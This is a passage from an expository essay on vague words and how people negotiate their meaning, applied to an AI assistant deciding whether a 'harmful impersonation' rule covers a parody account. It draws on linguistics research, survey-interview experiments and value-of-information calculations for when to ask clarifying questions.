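MacFarlane also offers evidence from the way people talk. When everyone knows that an apple is 80 mm across, and that size is a borderline case of "large", he finds it natural to say "I can't decide whether to count it as large" and odd to say "it might be large". When someone compares the apple with a baseball whose size they can't judge exactly, he finds "it might be as large as that baseball" natural and "we could count it as as large as that baseball" odd. This evidence depends on his own sense of what sounds natural, and other people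 may not find "I can't tell whether it's large" so strange. Égré and Spector, for instance, describe a person who knows Gloria's exact height as unsure whether she is tall.

If MacFarlane is right, people are free to fix a cut-off, but they rarely do. In *Vagueness as Indecision* he says that they usually have good reason to wait. A college admissions office, for example, starts with the applicants it will certainly accept or reject. Choosing a minimum test score before reading the other files would be foolish, because there might be a natural gap a few points lower, or too many applicants above the line. Legislators and judges sometimes leave a legal term open for similar reasons. A sharp line makes sense when people have to sort everything consistently, can apply the line reliably, and already know what the sorting is for. The apple plant may meet these conditions.

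An operator's instruction can fall on either side of MacFarlane's distinction. The company may have an unwritten rule that labelled parodies are fine, in which case the assistant doesn't know the rule and could learn it by asking. But if nobody at the company has ever thought about parodies, answering the same question requires a new decision. The assistant can't infer "what the operator meant" in that case, because the operator had no intention about parodies.

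### Discussing the word openly

Sometimes one person doesn't go along with how another has used a word, and says so. The result can be a word meaning negotiation. Noble, Viloria and colleagues (2021), in *What do you mean by negotiation?*, describe its structure using a model that Varonis and Gass developed in 1985 for conversations between language learners. The model has three parts:

- the *trigger*, a remark containing a word that causes trouble;
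- the *indicator*, in which another person signals the trouble;
- the *response*, in which the first speaker acknowledges the signal and may explain the word.

Suppose an assistant says that it can't help with harmful impersonation, and the user asks what it means by "harmful". The user's question is the indicator, and it makes the assistant's phrase a trigger. If the assistant explains that it means an account people could mistake for the mayor's own, that explanation is the response. Nobody could have identified the trigger beforehand, because the user might have accepted the refusal without comment.

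People who ask what someone means don't always get a response. Noble and colleagues collected 1,783 Twitter replies posted within 24 hours that contained some version of "what do you mean by". When they collected the rest of each conversation 48 hours later, only 671 (38%) had a later reply.

In *Word Meaning Negotiation in Online Discussion Forum Communication* (2015), the linguist Jenny Myrendal analysed how 60 discussions about a word's meaning continued on three Swedish forums. In one, a well-known blogger had written that her nanny had "escaped" during a family trip to the United States. A participant objected that prisoners and dogs can escape, but an employee can just quit. Another replied that "escape" was the correct word because the blogger had vouched for the nanny to get her a visa.

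Myrendal sorted what participants do into moves. *Not Just Semantics* (Larsson and Myrendal, 2024) defines four of them: the clarification request, *explicification* (giving a full or partial definition), exemplification and contrasting. Noble and colleagues also list objections and endorsements. The table applies each move to "harmful impersonation".

| Move | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
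| Clarification request | Asks what the word means | "What do you mean by harmful?" |
| Explicification | Gives a full or partial definition | "It's harmful if it misleads people about who is speaking." |
| Exemplification | Gives an example from another situation | "A fake charity account that collects donations would be harmful." |
| Contrasting | Compares the word with another word | "That's satire, which isn't the same as impersonation." |
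| Objection | Rejects a use of the word | "You can't call a labelled parody harmful." |
| Endorsement | Supports a use of the word | "Harmful is the right word for that." |

These moves affect the admissible cut-offs differently. Exemplification and objection each limit one side of the range, as the supervisor's remarks about apples do. Explicification can cover many cases at once, but it usually brings in another vague word. If "harmful" means misleading people, the speakers may next have to discuss how many people an account must mislead, and for how long. Contrasting can take a case out of the dispute. If the mayor's account is satire and not impersonation, the speakers no longer need to decide whether it is harmful impersonation.

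*Dialogue Acts and Updates for Semantic Coordination* (Larsson and Myrendal, 2017) sketched a formal account of how such moves change a word's meaning, and Noble and colleagues extended it from single moves to whole negotiations. In their model, speakers connect the disputed word to *anchors*, other expressions that can be examples of the word or partial definitions of it. Each speaker can assert the connection (+), deny it (−) or raise it as a question (?). Speakers can change their minds, and only their latest position counts.

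Suppose the user and assistant both say that misleading people is part of what "harmful impersonation" means. The user also denies that a labelled parody is an example of it, and the assistant only asks whether it is. Their positions are then:

- user: definition + (misleading people), example − (labelled parody);
- assistant: definition + (misleading people), example ? (labelled parody).

In the model, a connection changes the shared meaning only if every speaker takes the same position on it. Here the speakers agree only on the definition, so the parody stays unsettled until the assistant answers its own question or accepts the user's view.

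An anchor can need explaining too. Speakers may have to negotiate the meaning of "misleading", for example, and in the model they settle that word first, then use the result to update "harmful impersonation". This only works if the definitions aren't circular, so a speaker can't define "harmful" by "misleading" and also "misleading" by "harmful".

Noble and colleagues tested the model by having two linguists annotate each of 150 of the Twitter conversations. According to the slides for their talk, the two agreed 71% of the time on whether a conversation was a negotiation over a word, with a kappa of only 0.40. Agreement was higher on smaller questions, such as whether a speaker was asserting or denying a connection (93%, kappa 0.69). So the model can describe a negotiation reasonably well once people recognise it as one, but even specialists who have time to reread a conversation often disagree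 on whether it is a negotiation over a word.

### Not understanding and disagreeing

Myrendal distinguishes negotiations that start because someone doesn't understand a word from those that start because someone disagrees with how another person used it. If a patient mentions a "full body scan" and a friend asks what that is, an explanation is usually enough. But if someone says that telling children about Santa Claus is lying, and another person replies that this isn't what lying means, both already know the word and what parents say about Santa.

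A request for a definition can turn into a dispute over who gets to set the cut-off. In an exchange that Noble and colleagues found on Twitter, a football fan bets that Lionel Messi has scored fewer than five long-range goals. Another tells him to define "long range", because if it means from outside the penalty box, Messi has scored more such goals than another player. The first fan answers that outside the box isn't long range, and the second asks who says so, though neither has questioned where any of the shots came from.

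In *Misunderstanding the Concrete, Disagreeing about the Abstract*, three of these researchers (Noble, Larsson and Myrendal, 2025) later examined which words lead to which kind of negotiation. They used 392 negotiations from two collections of recorded speech and from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Of these, 216 (55%) came from non-understanding and 157 (40%) from disagreement. The other 19 fitted neither category, for example because a speaker only wanted to check that a different word would do.

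The researchers took concreteness ratings from an earlier study, in which more than 4,000 people had rated words from 1 (very abstract) to 5 (very concrete). "Power" scores 1.93 and "tent" 4.71. After leaving out rare categories, they fitted a statistical model to 337 negotiations. Abstract words were more likely to lead to disagreement, and concrete words to non-understanding. In the model, each extra point of concreteness lowered the odds that a negotiation came from disagreement by about 45%. The researchers suggest that abstract words may leave more room for different interpretations, or may matter more to people's ideological goals, but they didn't test either explanation.

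Where the conversation took place also made a large difference. In the model, the variation between the three collections was about as large as the effect of moving from one end of the concreteness scale to the other. In *Le corpus NeWMe*, which presents the full collection, Garí Soler, Myrendal and colleagues report that non-understanding is more common in speech and disagreement in online debates. For an early count, Larsson and Myrendal searched recorded British conversations for phrases such as "what do you mean by" and found 121 negotiations that came from non-understanding and only 6 from disagreement. People go to ChangeMyView to argue, so it isn't clear how much of the difference is due to writing itself.

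Disagreements also lasted longer, averaging 7.2 turns against 3.5 for non-understanding. The longest disagreement ran to 268 turns and the longest case of non-understanding to 27. The odds that a disagreement concerned what a word can mean in general, rather than what one speaker meant by it on one occasion, were more than eight times as high as for non-understanding.

The study supports only indirectly the idea that "harmful", an abstract word, will produce more disagreements than misunderstandings. A word can be vague without being abstract, as "tall" and "blue" are, since they describe things people can see. The study also included only negotiations that had already begun, so it can't show how often a word causes trouble. Still, a designer who assumes that every "what do you mean by harmful?" is a request for a definition will probably be wrong about some of them. A user who asks this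 after a refusal may understand what the assistant means and disagree with it.

### Arguing about how a word ought to be used

Larsson and Myrendal give an example that closely resembles a dispute over "harmful". People on a Swedish forum argued about whether piercing a young child's ears is child abuse. One said it clearly is, because it causes pain and a permanent change the child hasn't chosen. Another said it isn't. Nobody in the quoted posts disputed that piercing hurts or that the child didn't ask for it. They disagreed about whether those facts are enough to make it abuse, and each used a view of the word to support a view about ear piercing.

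Some of the participants gave definitions, which makes it easy to see that the word was at issue. In *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* (2023), the philosophers David Plunkett and Timothy Sundell describe disputes in which speakers appear to use a term in conflicting ways to advance views on how people should use it. They think people can have such a dispute without ever mentioning the word. On their account, someone who says only "parodies are harmful" uses the word "harmful" without mentioning it, but can still be arguing that the word covers parodies.

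Suppose two reviewers at the operator's company look at the labelled parody of the mayor, and one says it is harmful while the other says it isn't. They clearly disagree, even though both could be right by their own standards if they have different cut-offs for "harmful". On Plunkett and Sundell's account, they disagree because each is proposing a standard for the company to use, and the company can't use both.

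A common objection is that people don't think they are arguing about a word. The reviewers would probably say that they are arguing about the parody and what it does to people, and might be annoyed to be told otherwise. Another objection comes from *semantic externalism*, the view that what a word means depends partly on things outside the speaker's mind, such as how experts use it or the nature of the thing it refers to. If that is true of "harmful", both reviewers may already mean the same thing by it, in which case one of them would be wrong.

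In *Metalinguistic Negotiation and its Limits*, Chao defends the account against both worries. He argues that people can tell from cues in a conversation that their dispute is about meaning, and that the account is compatible with externalism. The first reply is plausible for the football fans, one of whom asked for a definition. It is less convincing when neither side discusses the word itself, because trained annotators often disagreed about whether a conversation was a negotiation over a word.

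The reviewers can test what kind of dispute they have by agreeing on the facts. Suppose both accept that the account is clearly labelled, that 5 in 100 viewers mistake it for the real one, and that nobody loses money. If they now agree, they had been disagreeing about the facts of the account. If they still disagree, another survey of its followers is unlikely to help. Even an externalist should accept this, unless the reviewers could discover some further fact about what harm is.

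They can still give each other reasons. One may argue that a strict standard would stop people from mocking politicians, and the other that a loose one would let impostors hide behind a small label. The reviewers could find out how often impostors label their accounts as parodies, and the answer might change somebody's mind. But they could agree on the facts and still disagree about how many successful impostors to tolerate for the sake of satire.

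Speakers may also want different things. Warglien and Gärdenfors point out in *Meaning Negotiation* that people who negotiate share an interest in agreeing but have diverging interests over what to agree on. Ann and Bob both wanted Bob to find the topology book, and neither cared which shades counted as blue. The worker in the sorting plant has every reason to copy his supervisor. But a user and an operator who disagree about "harmful" have different interests, because a looser standard gets the user help with his parody and may leave the operator to deal with the mayor's complaint. Each could understand how the other uses the word and still not want to adopt that use.

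The operator may be able to settle such a dispute with a rule that doesn't use the word "harmful". Under a rule such as "help with parody accounts only if the account name includes the word 'parody'", the assistant would know what to do with the mayor's account, and the two reviewers could both accept the rule while still disagreeing about whether the account is harmful.

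## Does asking bring people's understanding of a word together?

Experiments on survey interviews show that asking can bring people's understanding of a word closer together. When people could get an explanation of a word such as "furniture", they applied it much more consistently with the meaning the survey's designers intended. However, the gain came almost entirely from awkward cases, and people often didn't notice that they needed an explanation. The evidence is less clear for conversations between equals who have no official definition to consult, because questions in those experiments sometimes helped and sometimes hindered.

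### Is a lamp furniture?

US government surveys ask about ordinary things such as jobs, rooms and purchases, and their designers write official definitions of the words for them. Under the strictest rules, an interviewer reads each question exactly as written and never explains it, so that everyone hears the same words and no interviewer can steer the answers. If a respondent asks what a word means, the interviewer repeats the question or says "whatever it means to you".

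In *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews*, Schober, Conrad and Fricker (2004) tested whether people who hear the same words understand the same thing. In their main experiment, 55 professional interviewers from the US Census Bureau telephoned 109 paid respondents in a laboratory. Each respondent answered 12 questions from government surveys, four each about work, housing and purchases. The answers were about fictional people. Respondents could see these people's floor plans, job descriptions and receipts, but the interviewers couldn't. The researchers therefore knew which answers were right under the official definitions.

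Half of each respondent's scenarios were straightforward and half awkward. One question asked whether Pat had more than one job last week. In the straightforward version Pat babysits for one family, and in the awkward version for several. The official answer is no in both versions, because the definition counts babysitting for several employers as one job.

The researchers trained the interviewers in five styles, which differed in when they could explain a word and whether they had to read out the official definition.

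| When the interviewer explained a word | Wording | Median length of interview |
|---|---|---|
| Never | None | 3.41 minutes |
| Only when asked | Official definition | 7.83 minutes |
| Only when asked | Interviewer's own | 7.43 minutes |
| When asked, or when it seemed necessary | Official definition | 7.62 minutes |
| When asked, or when it seemed necessary | Interviewer's own | 11.47 minutes |

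In straightforward scenarios, respondents were almost always right, whatever the interviewing style. In awkward ones, they were right about 27% of the time without clarification and 87% of the time when interviewers could explain freely and without being asked. The other three styles fell in between. Across the five styles, accuracy tended to be about seven percentage points higher for each extra minute.

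A score of 27% means that the respondents used the word differently from the designers in cases the researchers had picked to bring out such differences. It doesn't mean that the respondents misused English, since a babysitter with three employers could reasonably say she has three jobs. Without the awkward scenarios, the strict interviews would have looked nearly perfect, as an assistant can when an operator tests it only on everyday requests.

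The interviewers' explanations were mostly questions and answers about what a word meant. One respondent asked whether a lamp counts as household furniture and was told that it doesn't, but she learned nothing else about the receipt. Free conversation also let interviewers ask about the case. When one pair discussed whether a fictional student did any work "for pay", the interviewer first gave a definition of pay that was not in the training materials. The respondent then mentioned that the student got a reduction in her tuition, and the interviewer realised that this counts. They needed both the interviewer's definition and the respondent's knowledge of the tuition reduction to reach the right answer.

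### Not knowing that you need to ask

People don't always know when a word might mislead them, so interviewers can't simply wait for questions. In the four groups where clarification was available, respondents asked for it on 47% of awkward questions and 16% of straightforward ones. They evidently had some sense of which questions were awkward, but they still failed to ask about more than half of them. In the strict group, respondents asked on only 1.6% of questions, perhaps because they soon learned that asking didn't help.

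Someone who thinks of a lamp as furniture can answer a question about furniture without seeing any need to ask what the word covers. Schober and colleagues give the example of a man who has bought tyres for his pickup truck and is asked about "car tyres". He may include them or leave them out without noticing that the question's designers could have intended the opposite. Marti and colleagues found that people also tend to overestimate how many others share their concepts, which gives them even less reason to check.

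Interviewers could make up for some of this by explaining a word without being asked. One respondent fell silent when asked how many hours a week a woman "usually" worked, and the interviewer took the pause as a cue to explain "usually". Interviewers who could explain words only on request could not act on such signs. They could respond to "Does babysitting for two families count as one job or two?" but not to "Well, I babysit for two families", which shows the same difficulty but isn't a question.

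An explanation also had to be relevant to help. In 46 awkward cases, interviewers gave accurate information that had no bearing on the scenario, and respondents answered correctly in only 15 (33%), hardly better than with no clarification. In one interview, a respondent asked what "part-time" meant, and the interviewer read out a long definition of a job that covered profits, irregular schedules and payment in room and board. The respondent said, "Okay. Now what was your question again?" This may help explain why unasked clarification worked best when interviewers could use their own words and choose the relevant part of the definition.

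Free clarification made interviews longer even where it didn't help. In straightforward scenarios, accuracy was already close to perfect under the strict rules, but the interviewer and respondent together used 727 words per question when the interviewer could explain freely, compared with 158 under the strict rules. The interviewers couldn't see the scenarios, so they didn't know which questions needed no explanation. When they explained only on request, the straightforward questions took little extra time, but respondents got more of the awkward ones wrong than when interviewers explained freely.

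The two extreme groups came from interviews in 1996 and the other three from 1998, so comparisons with the middle styles are less reliable than the main comparison. The researchers considered the groups comparable because the interviewing centre, questions and scenarios were the same and the people were similar.

In a smaller second study, 11 other interviewers from the same centre worked as usual with 21 new respondents. Accuracy was 98% in straightforward scenarios and 36% in awkward ones. Most of these interviewers kept close to the script, but when one departed from it in an awkward scenario, for example by asking a follow-up question, accuracy rose to 79%. The most experienced interviewers got the least accurate answers, possibly because they departed from the script less often, but 11 interviewers are too few to be confident about that.

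### Real households

Half the laboratory cases were awkward by design. If such cases were rare in real life, clarification would mostly waste time. Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, therefore had interviewers telephone 227 people across the United States and ask about their own homes and purchases. Everyone answered the same ten questions twice, about a week apart. The first interview was always strict. The second was strict for 118 people and conversational for the other 109, so in those 109 interviews the interviewer could say whatever was needed to get the intended meaning across.

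In the first interview, one woman said that five people lived in her home, then mentioned a sister at college. The interviewer asked how many people she would say lived there, and she repeated "five". In the second interview, she again said five. The interviewer then explained that the survey doesn't count people away at school, and she lowered her answer to four, although her household hadn't changed.

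Respondents changed 22% of their answers when the second interview was conversational and 11% when it was strict. Some changes are normal in any repeated survey, since people forget and make mistakes. The purchases people listed are better evidence that their understanding had improved. In the first interview, 57% of these purchases fitted the official definitions. In the second, the share was still 57% in strict interviews but rose to 95% in conversational ones.

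The researchers had no receipts to check, so they could tell whether a listed purchase belonged in the survey but not whether the list was complete. The conversational interviewers also told people at the start that official definitions might differ from their own and encouraged them to ask whenever they had any doubt. Part of the improvement could have come from that warning.

Even with this encouragement, people rarely asked. In a transcribed sample of 17 conversational interviews, respondents explicitly asked for clarification on 6 of 165 questions, or 4%. Interviewers clarified 143 questions, 137 of them without being asked, and often did so immediately after reading the question. In about three-quarters of those 143 cases, the respondent gave the same answer as in the first interview. The median conversational interview lasted nine minutes, compared with five for the strict ones.

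A traditional worry is that interviewers who explain words will each teach a slightly different meaning, so that the answers depend on who called. In the transcribed interviews, interviewers gave accurate definitions for 116 of 121 questions. Conrad and Schober also found no reliable differences between interviewers in the answers they collected about housing. But only five people conducted the conversational interviews, so the study couldn't rule out smaller differences or show that a large staff would do as well.

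Better wording can sometimes prevent misunderstandings without respondents having to ask. The survey's definition of "moving" expenses covers professional movers but not the costs of moving yourself. Of 139 misunderstandings about this question, 130 came from people including either their own travel costs or do-it-yourself expenses such as truck rental. A few extra words in the question could have prevented most of them. Misunderstandings about "household furniture", by contrast, involved 23 of the 26 parts of its definition. A question that covered all 23 would be very long, and every respondent would have to listen to it.

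The same comparison applies to an operator's instruction. One added sentence can settle most disputes about "harmful impersonation" if nearly all of them concern labelled parodies. If the disputes are spread across parodies, memorial accounts, historical figures, job applicants and a dozen other things, the operator can't anticipate them so easily, and clarifying questions are more useful.

### Two players and a maze

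The survey interviewers were passing on somebody else's definition, but people in ordinary conversation usually have no such definition and have to work out a shared way of speaking as they go. In *Saying what you mean in dialogue*, Garrod and Anderson (1987) designed a computer game to study how they do this.

Two players sit in separate rooms, and each sees the same maze of boxes joined by paths. Each has to reach a goal, but gates block some of the paths. A player's gates change when the *partner* steps on certain boxes, called switches, that only the player can see. So the players constantly have to find out where the other one is and direct them to a particular box. They can describe a location in four main ways:

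- by a visible shape, such as "the top left corner of the rectangle" (figural);
- by a route, such as "from the bottom right, two along and two up" (path);
- by a row or column and a position on it, such as "third row, two along" (line);
- by coordinates, such as "C4" (matrix).

Students at Glasgow University played 56 games and produced 1,396 descriptions. Partners' descriptions became more alike as they played. The researchers compared the first and second games of 20 pairs, and found that 10 pairs shared a main type of description in the first game and 19 did in the second. By chance, fewer than a third of pairs would have shared one. Players also tended to move from describing shapes and routes towards using lines and coordinates, which work in any maze.

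Players can use the same type of description but mean different things by it. Some pairs used "row" only for horizontal lines of boxes, and others only for vertical ones. In *Semantic negotiation in dialogue*, Mills and Healey (2008) point out that players can use the same coordinates but count from different sides, or one can start from zero and the other from one. They compare this to a European in an American hotel, where the ground floor is also the first floor. Such differences show up quickly in the maze, because a player who counts from the wrong side goes to the wrong box and the gate stays shut.

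Researchers disagree about what brings the players together. One explanation is *priming*, the tendency to reuse words and ideas that one has just heard. Another is positive feedback, such as an "okay" that confirms that a description worked. Mills and Redeker (2017), in *Amplifying signals of misunderstanding improves coordination in dialogue*, object that both would tend to preserve whatever worked first, but players change their descriptions even after they work. They may start by successfully using "the piece of the maze sticking out" and still end up saying "6,1" 45 minutes later.

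The third account is Patrick Healey's "running repairs" hypothesis, described in the workshop report *Working with troubles and failures in conversation between humans and robots*. According to this hypothesis, no two people ever understand exactly the same thing by a word, so successful communication depends on noticing misunderstandings and adjusting to them as they arise. For example, if one player says "third square, second row" and the other asks "third?", the first may add "from the right". Both players then know which side to count from, which they need to know before they can safely use coordinates.

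### Fake questions and vaguer ones

Mills and Healey (2006) tested whether questions cause this development in *Clarifying spatial descriptions*. They had pairs of students play 12 mazes while communicating through a chat program. For 21 pairs, the program occasionally inserted a clarification request that seemed to come from the partner. Some requests repeated a word from the description, such as "row?", and others were general, such as "what?" or "sorry?". After the player answered, the program replied "ok" and the real conversation resumed. Another 12 pairs played without interruptions.

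The fake questions slowed the players' shift toward more abstract descriptions. Uninterrupted pairs mostly came to use coordinates, while the most common descriptions among interrupted pairs relied on shapes in the maze. Each player got only about one fake question in every 40 turns, and nobody reported noticing that the questions were fake.

The effect wasn't obvious in the replies themselves. In 71% of the replies that described a location, players kept to the type of description they had just used. About two-thirds of the changes they did make were towards shapes and routes. A general "what?" also disrupted the conversation more than a repeated word did. Players took an average of 5.3 turns to describe a location again after "what?", compared with 3.2 after a repeated word. Mills and Healey suggest that the questions may have made players less confident in the conversation as a whole,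 and so more conservative in what they said next.

This result may count less against the repair account than it first appears to, because the fake questions came at random and reported trouble that the partner didn't have. A player who asks "row?" because she counts differently can use the answer, but the program that sent the fake questions couldn't. Later play in such games also complicates the result. According to Mills and Redeker, once the fake questions stopped, players who had received them used more abstract descriptions than uninterrupted players.

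A 2018 experiment by the same research group altered real questions instead of inventing them. When a player asked something specific such as "3rd?", the program replaced it with a vague "what?" before the partner saw it. The partner then knew less about what the problem was, so the problem seemed worse than it was. These pairs moved to abstract descriptions faster than pairs whose questions the program left alone. The researchers think the vaguer questions made players work harder to find and fix the difference in their understanding.

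The experiment also weakened positive signals by replacing words such as "okay" with hesitant ones such as "umm", which had no significant effect. The researchers conclude that dealing with misunderstandings drives coordination, and the contrast does favour repair over verbal approval. But evidence of success may still matter, because the program changed only the words. A partner who typed "umm" and then went to the right box still showed that the description had worked. Clark and Brennan likewise count a fitting reply as evidence of understanding.

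In *Self-Repair Increases Referential Coordination*, Mills and Redeker (2023) studied repairs that involve no question. Players sometimes deleted part of a message and rewrote it as they typed. The program showed some of these corrections to their partners, so if a player changed "top square" to "top row", the partner might see "top square umm I meant row". Thirty-three Dutch-speaking pairs played with exposed corrections and 24 without. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that a message had a 34% chance of containing coordinates with exposed corrections and a 2% chance without. The difference was statistically significant, though the estimates are imprecise, with ranges of 7% to 77% and 0% to 18%.

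The same pairs did worse at the game. Their odds of solving a maze were about 60% lower, and they sent about 20% more messages. Mills and Redeker reported in 2017 that players under this kind of manipulation caught up by the end, but in the 2023 analysis they still needed more messages in the last six mazes.

It isn't clear which part of the exposed corrections mattered. Some deleted words contained useful information. A player who sees "two, uh, three blocks from the left" learns that the partner is having trouble counting, which wouldn't be apparent from a tidy message. Other deletions were typing errors, which made messages harder to read and could have led players to think less of their partner and take more care. Either way, the result suggests that things other than questions can prompt people to work on a shared way of speaking.

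These experiments mainly measured how abstract the players' descriptions were, not how well the players agreed. In the 2023 experiment, players matched their partner's type of description about 98% of the time in the first six mazes and almost always in the last six. The exposed corrections didn't significantly change this. The researchers counted only two types, coordinates and everything else, so they could have missed finer mismatches. Still, the corrections seem to have affected which type of description the players settled on more than whether they settled on the same one.

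Evidence from other tasks suggests that people coordinate better when they can respond to each other. Mills and Redeker cite a drawing task in which players who couldn't mark each other's drawings were slower to develop abstract ways of communicating. They also cite an experiment in which people who only saw the signs that interacting pairs had produced later used less effective signs themselves. These findings support the value of interaction in general, and clarifying questions are only one part of that.

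### What carries over to "harmful"

The survey designers had decided what "furniture" covers before the telephone interviews began. Interviewers learned the definitions in about an hour, and a respondent's answer counted as right if it matched them. An operator can do something similar by deciding whether labelled parodies are harmful and writing the decision down. Until it does, there is no official answer to pass on or to score anyone against.

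An assistant that has only the instruction "refuse harmful requests" is much like a respondent in a strict interview. It has the operator's word but not the operator's definition, and nobody will explain the word during the conversation. The 27% accuracy rate for awkward cases depends on the scenarios the researchers chose, so it may not apply to the assistant.

The maze has no official vocabulary, but each description refers to a definite box. Players don't care whether they count from the left or the right, as long as both do the same. In a dispute over "harmful", the choice of standard matters in itself, because one standard permits the parody of the mayor and another forbids it. Two people could talk until they agreed on how to use the word and still have settled on a standard that the operator would reject.

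Survey respondents had little reason to prefer one definition of "furniture" to another. But a user who learns that the assistant will help with labelled parodies has a reason to say he will label his parody account, whether or not he will. Conrad and Schober don't extend their results to opinions or sensitive topics, partly because explaining a word such as "abortion" might influence people's answers. Explaining "harmful" raises a similar problem, since it can affect what the user reveals as well as what he understands.

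The findings about noticing depend less on having an official definition. A person can have a clear answer in mind and see no reason to ask, even though someone else would answer differently. This is as likely with "harmful" as with "furniture", and probably harder to discover afterwards. An operator's staff who wait for reviewers to ask about the word may therefore hear about only some of the cases on which they differ. They could instead raise the awkward cases themselves, as the conversational interviewers often did, by asking each reviewer what they would do with a labelled parody of the mayor, an unlabelled one, and a fan account that speaks in her voice.

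## When is a clarifying question worth its cost?

Asking takes time even when the answer changes nothing. In the household survey, most of the interviewers' explanations did not change the respondent's answer. Whether a question is worth asking depends on how likely the answer is to change what the asker does and how much that change would matter. Decision theorists combine the two in the *value of information*, the expected improvement in a decision from learning an answer before deciding.

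Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, set out how an AI assistant can calculate it. The assistant first estimates how well its best available action would turn out if it acted now. It then goes through the possible answers to a question, works out its best action after each one, and averages the results according to how likely each answer is. The difference is what the question is worth:

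value of a question = expected result of deciding after the answer − expected result of deciding now.

A clarifying question has no value if the assistant would do the same thing whatever the answer. The assistant should ask only if a question's value outweighs the burden of asking, which includes the user's time and patience. If several questions pass this test, it should choose the one that passes by the widest margin, then repeat the calculation once it has the answer.

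### One borderline request

Suppose a user asks how to impersonate the mayor on Instagram, and let p be the chance that the operator would count the request as harmful. The assistant loses 10 points for complying with a harmful request, 4 for refusing a harmless one, and 1 for asking a question. Its expected loss is 10p if it complies at once and 4(1 − p) if it refuses at once. If it asks and the answer is fully reliable, it loses only the 1 point for asking, whatever p is, because it always makes the right choice afterwards.

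| Chance that the operator would call it harmful | Comply at once | Refuse at once | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 3.8 | 1 |
| 30% | 3 | 2.8 | 1 |
| 80% | 8 | 0.8 | 1 |

Asking is the best choice when p is between 0.1 and 0.75. Below that range complying is better, and above it refusing is better. An assistant that couldn't ask should comply when p is below about 0.29 and refuse when it is higher. An answer is most useful at that threshold, where complying and refusing have the same expected loss.

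At p = 0.3, the best immediate action is to refuse, which carries a loss of 2.8 points. A fully reliable answer to a clarifying question would avoid that entire loss. Asking the question loses 1 point, so the assistant would be 1.8 points better off by asking.

Real answers are less reliable. Suppose the answer is right 80% of the time, whether or not the operator would object. The assistant will then wrongly comply in 6% of cases (0.3 × 0.2) and wrongly refuse in 14% (0.7 × 0.2). The total cost, including the question, is

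1 + 0.06 × 10 + 0.14 × 4 = 2.16.

This is still less than 2.8. If the answer is right only 60% of the time, the same calculation gives

1 + 0.12 × 10 + 0.28 × 4 = 3.32,

so the assistant should refuse without asking. The answer has to be right about 69% of the time for the question to pay for itself. Unreliable answers also narrow the range of requests that justify a question. With answers that are right 80% of the time, asking is best only when p is between about 0.20 and 0.42.

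An answer's reliability depends on who gives it. If the assistant asks whether a labelled parody counts as harmful, a user who wants help will probably say no whatever the operator thinks, and the assistant learns nothing from an answer that would be the same either way. The operator could answer reliably, but if reaching its staff subtracts 3 points, even a perfect answer isn't worth seeking for this one request.

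The rule doesn't determine the costs, so somebody at the operator's company has to set them. Setting them at 10 and 4 means judging one harmful reply to be two and a half times as bad as one needless refusal.

### Confidence and stakes

A simpler rule is to ask whenever the assistant's confidence falls below a fixed level, such as 90%. Dong and colleagues object that this ignores the stakes. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that a request is harmless. With the point values above, it should comply, because complying loses 0.5 points on average and asking loses 1. If a harmful reply would lose 100 points instead of 10, the assistant should ask even though it is still 95% sure, because complying would lose 5 points on average and refusing would lose 3.8.

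The researchers tested the calculation with two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tasks included choosing flights, shopping online, and guessing games in which correctly naming an animal earned 1 point and correctly diagnosing a disease earned 10. The calculation matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each condition.

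However, the method did worse than simpler ones in two settings with large penalties for asking questions. With the largest penalty, it lost 0.96 points on average, while an assistant that never asked broke even. Following the rule with accurate estimates should do at least as well on average as never asking, so the model's estimates of how much its questions would help were probably too high. The models' estimates of their own chances of being right were also less accurate for diseases than for animals.

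People are also more likely to ask when a mistake would be more serious, though doubt about what an instruction means has a larger effect. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 118 people instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" and had them rate how likely they were to take various actions. The rating for asking a question rose by about 20 points out of 100 when an instruction had two possible readings instead of one, but a third reading added nothing. In some scenarios a mistake meant opening the wrong cabinet, and in others it meant breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. The more serious mistakes raised the rating by an estimated average of only about 4.5 points.

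In another experiment, 125 people played roles such as a bartender whose customer asks what drinks are available. When the list was long, participants asked about the customer's tastes more often if those tastes were uncertain. When the list was short, uncertainty had no clear effect on how often they asked, but it made them more likely to name every drink. Listing four drinks takes little effort, so a question would have saved them little.

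### Informative but useless questions

The assistant can learn a lot from the answer to a question without getting any help in deciding what to do. Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit, and a choice among four equally likely options has two. The *information gain* of a question is how much its answer reduces uncertainty on average.

Suppose the user who wants to impersonate "our mayor" is equally likely to live in any of four towns. Asking which town removes two bits of uncertainty, but if the operator's view is the same for all four mayors, the answer can't help the assistant choose between complying and refusing. Now suppose the operator objects only to unlabelled accounts, and this one has a 30% chance of being unlabelled. Asking about the label removes only 0.88 bits, but the question is worth 2.8 points if the answer is reliable.

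Even an answer about harm can be useless, because it may not change what the assistant does. Suppose p is 0.11, and the user's answer about how many followers they expect would change it to 0.02 or 0.20 with equal probability. The assistant would know more about the operator's likely view but would comply either way, because both values are below 0.29.

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. A user requests an image of a family having breakfast, and the assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the image is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more. Horvitz had already recommended in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* that software assistants use dialogue to settle the key uncertainties about a user's goals, taking into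 account the burden it places on the user.

Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small model to ask useful questions about images. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and rewarded the model for the share of missing details it recovered by questioning a simulated user. The reward counted every missing detail equally, but the researchers had removed important details more often than minor ones. With the same number of questions, the trained model recovered 78% of the details and the untrained one 28%. Without questions, both recovered about 14%, so training improved the model's questions rather than its guesses.

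The researchers then had 76 people try to recreate photographs with the two models. Participants could stop answering questions whenever they liked. With the trained model, they got closer matches, answered fewer questions and spent less time. In the simulated tests, though, the trained model's questions were at least 20 words longer on average, so the number of questions doesn't fully measure the burden on the user.

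### REVOIR step by step

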